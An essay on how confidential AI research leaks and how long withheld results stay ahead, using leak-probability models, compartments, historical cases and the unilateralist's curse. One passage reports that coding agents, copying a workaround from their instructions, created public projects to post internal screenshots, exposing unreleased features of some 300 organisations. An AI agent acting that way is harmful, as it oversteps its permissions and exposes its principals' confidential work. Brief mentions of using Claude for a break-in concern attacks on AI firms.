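Copying a file takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so an inspector who counts files finds none missing. Copying may also leave no trace, as when a reader photographs the screen. An intruder who takes over a reader's account can copy everything the account can open, including documents the reader has never looked at. In September 2026, testers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI and reached its private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026).

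Readers also make copies without meaning to. Someone who pastes a paragraph into an AI service for a summary may leave the text with the company that runs the model and with every reseller that passes the request along. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes an experiment by HD Moore, a researcher at the security firm Dragos, who sent nearly two million requests to AI services between July and November 2026. Each contained a fake secret, such as a unique web address or access key, and Moore watched for anyone using it. Strangers tried some of the keys, in several cases within hours, and Moore found signs of compromise at at least three companies that host models. Someone in China opened one of the addresses 24 days after Moore sent it. People opened some addresses days later even though Moore had chosen a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. A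 developer that counts only its approved readers may therefore be undercounting the places where a report exists, though the experiment doesn't show that every AI service leaks.

### The Microsoft argument

In 2002 four Microsoft researchers argued that copy protection for films, music and software was bound to fail. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, start from three assumptions:

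1. Some of the people who receive a widely distributed work will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast networks connect these people.

Once one person has made an unprotected copy of a work, everyone else can get it from that person or from someone further along the chain, so the protection has to fail only once. Freedom to Tinker (2002), a technology policy blog, summed this up as "break once, infringe anywhere". Stronger protection on the remaining copies achieves little, because people can get an unprotected one instead.

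Biddle and colleagues wrote about works sold to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous customers and explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, so their assumptions seem a poor fit for a report with 30 readers.

The first assumption depends on a large number of recipients. Suppose that one customer in 10,000 is able and willing to strip the protection from a film. Ten million customers will include about 1,000 such people, so a leak is practically certain. Among 30 readers, the chance of finding one is about 0.3 percent. A report is much easier to copy than a protected film, though, since anyone with a phone can photograph a page, so the risk depends on how many of the 30 are willing to do it.

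The second assumption is therefore the weakest. People who copy films want to watch them, and each runs only a small risk of punishment. The 30 readers already have the report, so they gain nothing by copying it for themselves, and they could lose their jobs. The danger is that a few outsiders may want it very badly. A foreign intelligence service would pay a great deal for the report, even if hardly anyone else would bother to download it.

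A long report takes up less space than a song, so the network is no obstacle to sharing it. But a fast connection is useful only to people who know whom to ask. Biddle and colleagues list a search mechanism among the things that file sharing needs. A spy looking for the report must likewise first work out who the 30 readers are, and a careless catalogue entry would make that easier.

Biddle and colleagues also concluded that if people copied files only within isolated groups of friends, even weak protection would be highly effective, because a break in one group would not reach the others. But they doubted that real groups stay isolated. Students belong to a family, a dormitory and several clubs, and carry files between them. Employees similarly change jobs, sit on industry panels and work with outside evaluators.

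The argument applies in full once a report is on the public internet, because it is then a widely distributed work. After a private leak, such as an engineer selling a training method to one rival, the developer still has good reason to guard the remaining copies, because the other rivals don't have the method and the buyer probably wants to keep it from them.

### The chance that one of N readers leaks

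Let p be the chance that a given reader leaks a document in a given year. If there are N readers and they act independently, the chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Conjecture used the same arithmetic to justify its short access lists. If each reader has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking a secret in a given year, the yearly chance of a leak is about 5 percent with 50 readers and 63 percent with 1,000. The risk also grows with time, so 50 people holding a secret for ten years have the same 39 percent chance of a leak as 500 people holding it for one.

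It is hard to choose p, the chance that any one person exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes (2016) tried to estimate it in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* from three American scandals that insiders exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study that left men's syphilis untreated, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. For each, Grimes used the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. The estimates range from about 4 in a million per person per year for PRISM to 245 in a million for the FBI.

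| Yearly chance that one reader leaks | 30 readers | 50 readers | 1,000 readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 percent (illustrative) | 3.0 percent | 4.9 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.0245 percent (Grimes's highest estimate) | 0.7 percent | 1.2 percent | 22 percent |
| 0.0004 percent (Grimes's lowest estimate) | 0.01 percent | 0.02 percent | 0.4 percent |

These estimates are very sensitive to the number of people assumed to have known the secret. The PRISM figure assumes that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about the programme. Grimes accepts that this is far too many, but chose it to produce the lowest plausible p. If only about 120 people knew, the same method gives a p of 0.1 percent, roughly 250 times as high.

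In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) calls the headcounts guesswork and objects that three cases are too few, that none involves a small group, and that the sample contains no secrets that people kept. Leaving these secrets out raises the estimate of p, while the inflated headcounts lower it, so it isn't clear which way the result is wrong. Robbins also found a mathematical error in how the model treats groups whose size changes. Grimes replaced the equation in a *Correction* (2016) and noted that the paper's conclusions, which rest on groups of constant size, still stood. The philosopher Kurtis Hagen goes further in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), arguing that the evidence for the general claim is poor and that some kinds of conspiracy probably don't tend to fail.

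Another reason not to apply these numbers to an AI developer is that all three scandals involved wrongdoing, which gave insiders a moral reason to speak out. An engineer who knows about an unpatched software flaw has no such reason to publish it, but could sell it. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for predicting leaks, because halving a short list of readers roughly halves the risk from those readers, whatever the true value of p.

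### When leaks are not independent

*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper built on the same model, describes leaks as independent events in a "memoryless" process, but real leaks often have a common cause. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a bitter dispute raises each reader's chance of leaking to 1 percent. Each reader's average chance is still 0.1 percent a year. For 50 readers, the yearly risk of a leak falls slightly, from 4.9 to 4.0 percent. For 1,000 readers, it falls from 63 to 10 percent, but about ten people leak in the bad year. The simple formula can therefore badly overstate how often large groups leak and understate how much comes out when they do.

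OpenAI's dismissal of three staff over alleged leaks may be an example of leaks that are not independent, although the three dispute its account. *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026) identifies them as two safety researchers and a programme manager. If OpenAI's account is right, three leakers at once would be a remarkable coincidence if each person independently had a 0.1 percent chance of leaking, but not if they were colleagues who shared a worry.

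AI agents can also fail together simply because they copy each other's methods. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports that coding agents at organisations including a leading AI lab had been posting pictures of unreleased software publicly. Programmers often attach screenshots to a proposed change so that colleagues can review it. GitHub, where many companies store their code, gave agents no way to attach images to private projects, so the agents created public projects for the images. In one case, this workaround ended up in an agent's instructions, and many agents then followed it for every task, exposing features months before their release. No employee had decided to leak anything, and 93 percent of the affected organisations' images were in projects under developers' own usernames, where the company was less likely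 to look.

The formula also leaves out break-ins, because Grimes deliberately counted only leaks from inside. If intruders have a 2 percent chance each year of getting into the server that holds a report, and p is 0.1 percent, the total risk with 30 readers is 4.9 percent. Cutting the list to 10 readers lowers the risk to 3 percent, but shortening it further cannot bring the risk below 2 percent.

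p is an average over people who differ in how much risk they pose. A manager normally chooses the most trusted colleagues first, so the thirtieth reader may add more risk than the third. One determined spy also poses more risk than dozens of slightly careless colleagues, and a developer can't tell from the average whether it employs a spy.

### Compartments limit the size of a leak

Suppose that a developer has 1,000 research staff, p is 0.1 percent, and anyone who leaks takes everything they can open. If all the staff can open everything, there is a 63 percent chance each year that all the developer's secrets get out. If the developer instead divides the secrets equally into 20 compartments, with 50 people in each, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63 percent, because the number of staff is the same. But each compartment has only a 4.9 percent chance of leaking, so on average the developer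 loses about 5 percent of its secrets a year instead of 63 percent.

Compartments help because fewer people can read each secret, and a leaker has access to fewer of them. This benefit shrinks when people need to work across compartments. If every employee belongs to two, each compartment has 100 members and a 9.5 percent chance of leaking. The example assumes that all secrets are equally valuable, but a single leak of a compact, valuable training method could still be very damaging.

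Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want compartments to reduce how many devices hold each insight, as well as how many people know it completely. A file on 50 laptops and in 50 mailboxes gives an intruder 100 places to look, even if all 50 owners are trustworthy.

### Four leaks and the attempts to undo them

| Material | Authorised readers | Time to spread | Did removal work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
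| US military and diplomatic files, 2010 | Between about 500,000 and 3 million people with access to the network, by different estimates | Months from copying to publication; over 1,000 duplicate websites about a week after companies cut off the original | No |
| Nuclear weapon designs in the Tinner case, destroyed in 2007–08 | None in the smuggling network | Unknown | Only for the copies the Swiss authorities could find |
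| Weights of Meta's LLaMA models, 2023 | Approved researchers; the number at the time of the leak is not public | About a week from release to a public download link | No |
| Source code of Anthropic's Claude Code, 2026 | Anthropic staff; the number is not public | Hours | No, despite thousands of removals |

Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied more than 700,000 documents in early 2010, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables, and sent them to WikiLeaks. Manning put some of the material on a rewritable disc that had held music. No alarm alerted the army, and investigators learned of the leak in May because Manning had confided in a former hacker, who reported it.

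WikiLeaks began publishing the cables in November. Amazon stopped hosting the site on 1 December, and its domain name service provider dropped it soon afterwards, but supporters quickly put up copies of the site. At first WikiLeaks and several newspapers released only selected cables, with some names removed. However, an encrypted file containing the full set was already circulating, and nobody could recall the copies when a book by two *Guardian* journalists printed the password in February 2011. That summer, readers realised that the password opened the file, and in September WikiLeaks published all the cables unredacted.

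The measures that helped were meant to prevent future leaks. The State Department disconnected its database of cables from the shared military network, and the Defense Department restricted the use of removable discs on classified computers. Both measures reduced how much a single reader could take, but they also somewhat reduced the information sharing that the 9/11 Commission had asked for.

Investigators found nuclear weapon designs on the computers of Friedrich Tinner and his two sons, Swiss engineers who worked with the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, and it announced the destruction the following May. In 2009 it admitted that copies of some of them had turned up in the federal prosecutor's archive. Destroying the known copies prevented anyone from stealing them from the Swiss authorities. But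 American newspapers reported that investigators had also found designs on the network's computers in other countries, and nobody could establish who else had them. If the designs had existed only as 30 numbered paper copies, the Swiss could at least have known how many they still had to find.

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to approved researchers who had applied and accepted its conditions. A public download link appeared about a week later. Meta had some copies removed from GitHub and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, but the weights spread mainly through BitTorrent, in which users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so Meta had no central host to contact. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that nobody can recall published weights and that anyone who has them can go on copying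 them indefinitely. In July 2023 Meta released the successor models for download under a fairly permissive licence, which made the original restriction largely pointless.

Anthropic accidentally released internal material twice within days in March 2026. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company first left close to 3,000 internal files open to the public, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model. On 31 March, it published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which ran to around 500,000 lines. At 50 lines a page, the code would fill about 10,000 pages, more than the Pentagon Papers. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the release included a file that pointed to an archive of the code on Anthropic's cloud storage, and within hours people had copied and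 analyzed the code.

The code contained the instructions and software that turn a Claude model into a coding assistant, along with dozens of finished features that Anthropic had not yet launched, but not the model's weights. Anthropic attributed the release to human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. An outside security researcher told Nolan that details of the company's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers get around its safeguards. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. Clearances and compartments would not have helped in these cases, because the company itself, not a reader, released the files to everyone.

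Anthropic asked GitHub to remove the copies. Citing The Wall Street Journal, PYMNTS's *Claude Leak Leaves Anthropic Fighting to Protect Its Edge* (2026) reports that the requests had taken down more than 8,000 copies and adaptations by 1 April. Anthropic then narrowed the request to 96, saying that the original had reached more accounts than intended. Under GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), removing a project does not remove its forks, the linked copies that other users have made, unless the copyright owner's notice explicitly includes them. This makes precise requests laborious, and owners risk missing infringing copies or removing legitimate ones.

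A programmer used AI tools to rewrite Claude Code's functions in other programming languages, and the rewritten version also spread widely. Copyright protects code as written but not the underlying method, so a takedown notice is of little use against a rewrite. International Business Times UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* calls the attempts at removal futile. That is fair if the aim was secrecy, but the notices may have helped discourage ordinary companies from building on the code, because, as Biddle and colleagues observed, corporations mostly try to stay within the law.

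A takedown notice confirms to anyone who sees it that the leaked text is genuine, which is an added risk when the document is dangerous rather than merely valuable. A developer that finds one of its hazardous reports on an obscure forum might do better to quietly ask the forum's owner to remove it before many people notice.

### Having the file but not the skill

A leaked document doesn't automatically give its new owner the ability it describes. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed nuclear weapon designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that designing a bomb depends heavily on judgement that designers acquire through years of practice and work with experienced colleagues. Written instructions and computer programs capture only part of it. They suggested that if every country stopped designing and testing nuclear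 weapons, this knowledge could fade until someone had to reinvent the bomb.

Early nuclear weapons programs offer some evidence that copied information does not replace practical skill. The Soviet Union had Klaus Fuchs's description of the plutonium bomb in 1945 but did not test a bomb until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Britain did not test a bomb until 1952. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, so lack of skill explains only part of the delay.

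A cleaner example is the United States' trouble repeating its own work. Around 2000 it needed to make more of a secret material, codenamed Fogbank, for an ageing warhead. The original factory had closed, most of the experienced staff had left, and the surviving records were incomplete. When engineers restarted production, the new material had problems. They eventually discovered that the old process had relied on an impurity that the modern process removed. The original workers had never written this down because they had not known it mattered.

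How well an AI developer is protected after a document is stolen depends on what else the thief needs to use it. Someone who steals a working attack on a web server can run it. A stolen training method is less immediately useful to someone without computing power and skilled engineers. A laboratory procedure may be the hardest to use, because it requires practical skill as well as materials.

AI tools reduce the need for expertise most where a computer can test the result. The rewriting of Claude Code is an example. A programmer no longer has to understand half a million lines of unfamiliar code to use them, because an AI tool can translate a piece, run it, read the error and try again. Much of the skill in training models is also in troubleshooting code, so a leaked training method probably takes fewer experts to use than it did a few years ago. The cost of large training runs still limits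 how many attempts a thief can make.

The evidence from biology is mixed and already dated. In 2025 SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems that textbooks rarely cover. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. That summer Active Site, a research organisation, tested whether AI models help people do the laboratory work itself, in a trial where 153 novices attempted a series of virology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the core tasks, compared with about 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual steps. Models have improved greatly since mid-2025, so the trial is weak evidence of how much today's models would help novices.

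A group that steals a file describing a procedure it can't follow may keep it until better models can explain the missing steps. When a developer decides how tightly to restrict a document, it therefore has to consider both the skills readers have now and the help they are likely to have for as long as the contents remain dangerous.

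## How long a withheld result stays ahead of independent discovery

Even if a withheld result never leaks, someone else may discover it independently. Anthropic and OpenAI noted that the cryptographic weaknesses they are withholding had always existed, so any capable searcher could find them. Searching also becomes easier once people know there is something to find, because they no longer risk spending years on an impossible task.

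In RAND's terms, a result's shelf life ends when something better replaces it or another party finds it. Nobody can measure a shelf life in advance, but the dates are well documented for a few results that organisations once kept secret.

### Two secrets in cryptography

Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody there looked for an alternative because it seemed impossible. He changed his mind after reading a wartime telephone company report that described how a listener could mask a caller's voice by adding noise to the line, then subtract the noise, which only the listener knew. In January 1970 Ellis showed in an internal report that written messages could be protected in a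 similar way, with the recipient taking part in the encryption.

His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. The recipient multiplies two large primes, P and Q, and sends the product N to the sender. The sender encrypts a message M by computing the remainder when M^N is divided by N. Decrypting it requires P and Q, which are very hard to recover from a large N. In 1977 three researchers at MIT published RSA, which uses M^e instead of M^N and lets the recipient choose e. Cocks's method is the special case in which e equals N.

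| Result | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption without a shared key | Ellis, report of January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | About 6 years |
| Encryption with a product of two primes | Cocks, report of November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Malcolm Williamson, report of August 1976, though he had the idea much earlier | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months from the report |
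| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Several researchers, by 1990 | About 16 years |

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman did not know about the work at Britain's GCHQ, according to the Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. Diffie later accepted that GCHQ had invented the idea in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ revealed its work only in 1997, two decades after outsiders published the main methods. Outsiders also found an encryption scheme that GCHQ had not, based on the "knapsack problem", although schemes of that kind turned out to be weak.

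The last row of the table concerns the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM designed and the US government adopted in 1977. IBM's designers knew of a powerful attack in which the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how the difference changes inside the cipher. DES mixes a secret key k into a message with an operation called XOR, written ⊕. If the two messages at some stage are a and b, then (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b. The key cancels out, so the attacker can compare the two inputs to the next step without knowing k.

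The IBM team that designed DES strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis but, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain how. Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers. Some of the ideas appeared publicly in 1988. In 1989 Adi Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without saying how it worked, and the following year Sean Murphy published the method. Shamir and Eli Biham published papers soon after.

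IBM protected DES by keeping the attack secret, but other designers went on building ciphers without knowing they had to withstand it. *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (Biham and Shamir, 1993) applies the attack to several of these ciphers and shows that almost any structural change to DES makes it much weaker. IBM's secrecy also added to suspicions that DES contained a trap door.

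These gaps come only from secrets that outsiders rediscovered and the first finders then admitted to. The table omits secrets that nobody has rediscovered, so the gaps may understate how long secrets last. Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, and he refused to say.

### The physicists who tried to keep fission quiet

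In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard feared that each split would release more neutrons, starting a chain reaction that someone could use in a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) uses letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret.

Szilard first approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris was investigating the same question, and told him that a cable might follow if the Americans agreed on a policy. The French heard nothing more for weeks, assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons. Fermi's and Szilard's groups had found the same thing and asked the *Physical Review*, the main American physics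 journal, to delay their papers.

On 31 March Szilard's circle cabled a fuller plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to record who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was safe. Cooperating laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would receive the manuscripts, making the plan a form of tiered access. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting that it would work.

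Joliot-Curie refused to join the pact to withhold results. He believed in open science, and his team feared losing credit and funding if someone else published first. They doubted that every laboratory would comply with a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia, and they expected copies of withheld papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A misleading press report had also persuaded them that an American laboratory had already announced the crucial result, but that laboratory had found only a harmless side effect.

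In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Germany wrote to two government ministries, and a British physicist decided to warn his own government. By then the Americans had given up on secrecy and released their papers.

Self-censorship worked better a year later, in spring 1940, when Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong, and turned to a much rarer material that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

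In June the *Physical Review* printed a paper describing the first step towards making plutonium. Its authors had not seen the connection to fission research. After protests from as far away as Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee before publication. The committee passed sensitive papers only to selected readers, and Breit told the editors that he expected to publish them eventually with their original dates. Within weeks, American fission research had disappeared from the journals. The restrictions lasted through the war. APS News (2024) describes a 1946 appeal to publish what journals had withheld, issued when the army wanted to relax the restrictions.

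The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics and concluded, correctly, that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one, according to a review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in the New York Review of Books. BioEd Online calls the withheld papers "a rather eloquent statement of the nation's intent".

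Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. Soviet spies had also separately obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. But Flerov's inference was sound. An AI developer that suddenly stops publishing on a subject could give away the same kind of information, and might avoid this by continuing to release its routine work.

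### The Nth Country Experiment

After Hiroshima, every physicist knew that an atomic bomb was possible. In May 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, began testing how close someone could get to a bomb design with that knowledge and public sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) reports that the laboratory hired three physicists with recent doctorates and little or no experience in nuclear physics. They had to design a bomb using only unclassified information. The "Nth country" was whichever country might next acquire nuclear weapons.

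The Nth Country Experiment ended in April 1967. A State Department notice quoted by the National Security Archive reported that the three physicists, working part-time, had reached a workable design in about three years. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) summarises interviews in which the physicists said they later learned that their device would have been about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The government released part of the final report in 1995. The cuts included the bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists had read, presumably because it would have shown others which public sources were useful.

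The historian Alex Wellerstein is less sure about the result. In *Weekly document 8 reexamining the nth country experiment 1967* (2012), he says a more experienced team with some engineering and chemistry skills might have had a different result, but calls this a hunch. He also stresses that the three physicists never had to obtain the nuclear material or build anything. The experiment is therefore good evidence that secrecy about the basic design would not delay a capable team for long, but weak evidence about how quickly a country could acquire a bomb.

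The Soviet hydrogen bomb is a useful comparison because the design had to work when tested. Holloway found no evidence of leaks about the American design after Klaus Fuchs left Los Alamos, and the early ideas Fuchs had passed on were misleading. Soviet scientists knew that the Americans had succeeded but apparently did not know how. They nevertheless tested a bomb with features similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test.

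### Rediscovery with and without a hint

How long a withheld result stays ahead of independent discovery depends partly on how much its holder has already disclosed. Diffie and Hellman had no reason to think that a British agency had already solved their problem, whereas Soviet bomb designers knew that a bomb could be built. The researcher who matched Google's withheld quantum circuits in about two months knew that a solution existed, and also had exact figures to aim for and the team's earlier papers to draw on.

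Evidence from 2026 suggests that others can independently discover some withheld results very soon, even without an obvious hint. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question that had been open since the late 1970s. The two proofs may have been finished further apart than the shared date suggests, because a company with a finished proof has good reason to publish it as soon as a rival does. But unless OpenAI produced its proof within hours of seeing Anthropic's, both companies had been working on one. If Anthropic had kept its proof secret, its lead might have been very short.

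The cryptographic weaknesses are harder to interpret because Anthropic and OpenAI, which found them separately, have not said when they did so or whether they found the same ones. If they found different weaknesses, neither company repeated the other's discovery, though a third laboratory would then have more to find.

OpenAI published a faster method of multiplying large matrices in October 2026. Outside researchers have since proved that it works, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026). Because they could see the method, they didn't have to search for it. Their work therefore shows how quickly specialists can absorb a published result, but not how long OpenAI could have stayed ahead by withholding it.

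Withheld training methods may stay ahead of independent discovery for longer. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) tested whether AI models could invent such a method. It gave two models a problem that a recent human method had solved, without showing them the method, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models that already knew about the method did better but did not fully solve the task.

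The difference may come from how easily a model can check its work. A computer can check a proof, so a laboratory can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that succeeds. Testing a training method, by contrast, takes expensive experiments with ambiguous results. But Epoch AI's findings are weak evidence that any particular method will stay secret, because a rival has skilled researchers and a far larger budget, and both models already have successors.

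AI may also shorten the gap between independent discoveries, because laboratories whose models have similar abilities and have learned from much the same literature will tend to solve a problem at around the same time. The past gaps in cryptography date from when a few people worked at human speed, so they probably overstate how long a company could stay ahead by withholding a mathematical result today.

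### The unilateralist's curse

Once several laboratories have the same result, any one of them can end the secrecy for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains that when members of a well-meaning group each decide separately whether to do something, the group acts more often than it should, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

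Suppose publishing a result would do more harm than good, with a net value of −1. Each laboratory estimates this value with a normally distributed error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory publishes if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than +1. The chance of that is about 15.9 percent. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N laboratories publishes is 1 − 0.841^N.

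| Laboratories with the result | Chance that someone publishes |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 percent |
| 2 | 29 percent |
| 5 | 58 percent |
| 10 | 82 percent |

None of these laboratories is careless or selfish. The effect is weaker when they have the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, and stronger when some of them would profit from publishing.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for the holders to discuss the decision. If five laboratories average their estimates, their errors partly cancel, and the chance that the average is above zero is only about 1.3 percent. But a laboratory has to find the others first, and asking around could reveal to a competitor that the result exists. Discussion can also fail, as it did between Szilard and Joliot-Curie.

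A laboratory can instead correct for the curse on its own by requiring stronger evidence before it publishes. In the example, five laboratories could bring the group's risk back down to 16 percent if each published only when its estimate exceeded about +0.8. To choose that threshold, they need to know how many laboratories have the result, which is difficult when each is keeping it secret. If a laboratory with a beneficial result, worth +1, wrongly believes that four others have it, the higher threshold cuts its chance of publishing from 84 to 57 percent.

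The remaining remedy is to defer to the group, for example by accepting a majority vote or the decision of a body that everyone recognises. A majority of the five would wrongly favour publication only about 3 percent of the time. Fermi did something similar in March 1939, when he opposed secrecy but agreed to delay publication if most of his colleagues wanted to. But the majority may be wrong, or may have its own reasons for silence. Strict deference would discourage an employee from exposing a danger that a whole industry preferred to hide.

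Giving every holder a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic holder could keep a useful finding secret indefinitely. Conjecture's rule has this drawback, since it requires every project member to agree before a secret project is opened up. All of these remedies also need the least cautious holder to take part, and a laboratory that does not trust its rivals to stay silent has a reason to publish first.

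### How much to spend on keeping a secret

The sooner others would find a result on their own, the less a developer gains by preventing leaks. Let h be the yearly rate at which others would find the result and q the yearly rate at which it would leak. If both rates are constant, the result stays secret for 1/(h + q) years on average, or 1/h years if there are no leaks. The table assumes a leak rate of 0.1 a year, or one leak per decade on average.

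| Average time to rediscovery | Average life with leaks | Gain from stopping every leak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 5.7 months | About 9 days |
| 2 years | 20 months | 4 months |
| 20 years | 6.7 years | 13.3 years |

Perfect security provides 40 times as much extra time for the 20-year secret as for the two-year one. For a training method, the developer can multiply the extra time by the method's yearly value and compare the result with the cost of protection, including slower research. The gain is smaller if the method becomes obsolete before anyone rediscovers it.

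A developer withholding a dangerous finding also needs to know whether it will stay secret until people are protected. If rediscovery takes two years on average and nothing leaks, the finding has an 88 percent chance of staying secret for the 90 days that a software maintainer needs for a repair. Its chance of staying secret for nine years, roughly the time until Britain's 2035 target for replacing vulnerable cryptography, is about 1 percent. Past a certain point, money is better spent on speeding up the replacement than on guarding the finding. Goldwasser also recommends building systems with enough margin to withstand better attacks, which helps no matter who discovers the attacks.

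Some security measures take longer to set up than many secrets last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise developers that may eventually need RAND's top two levels of protection to start planning now for measures that take a long time, such as secure buildings and staff vetting. One insight that stays secret for six months could not justify a new building, but a steady supply of such insights might, because the building would protect each one in turn.

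A developer should also update its estimate of how long a result will stay ahead when a rival announces a similar result, a key employee leaves or a much stronger model appears. It could test the estimate by giving the problem, without the answer, to the best models its rivals could use. If one of them solves it, others will probably find the result soon. The developer should run this test on its own computers where possible, since the question itself could be a useful hint to anyone who sees it.
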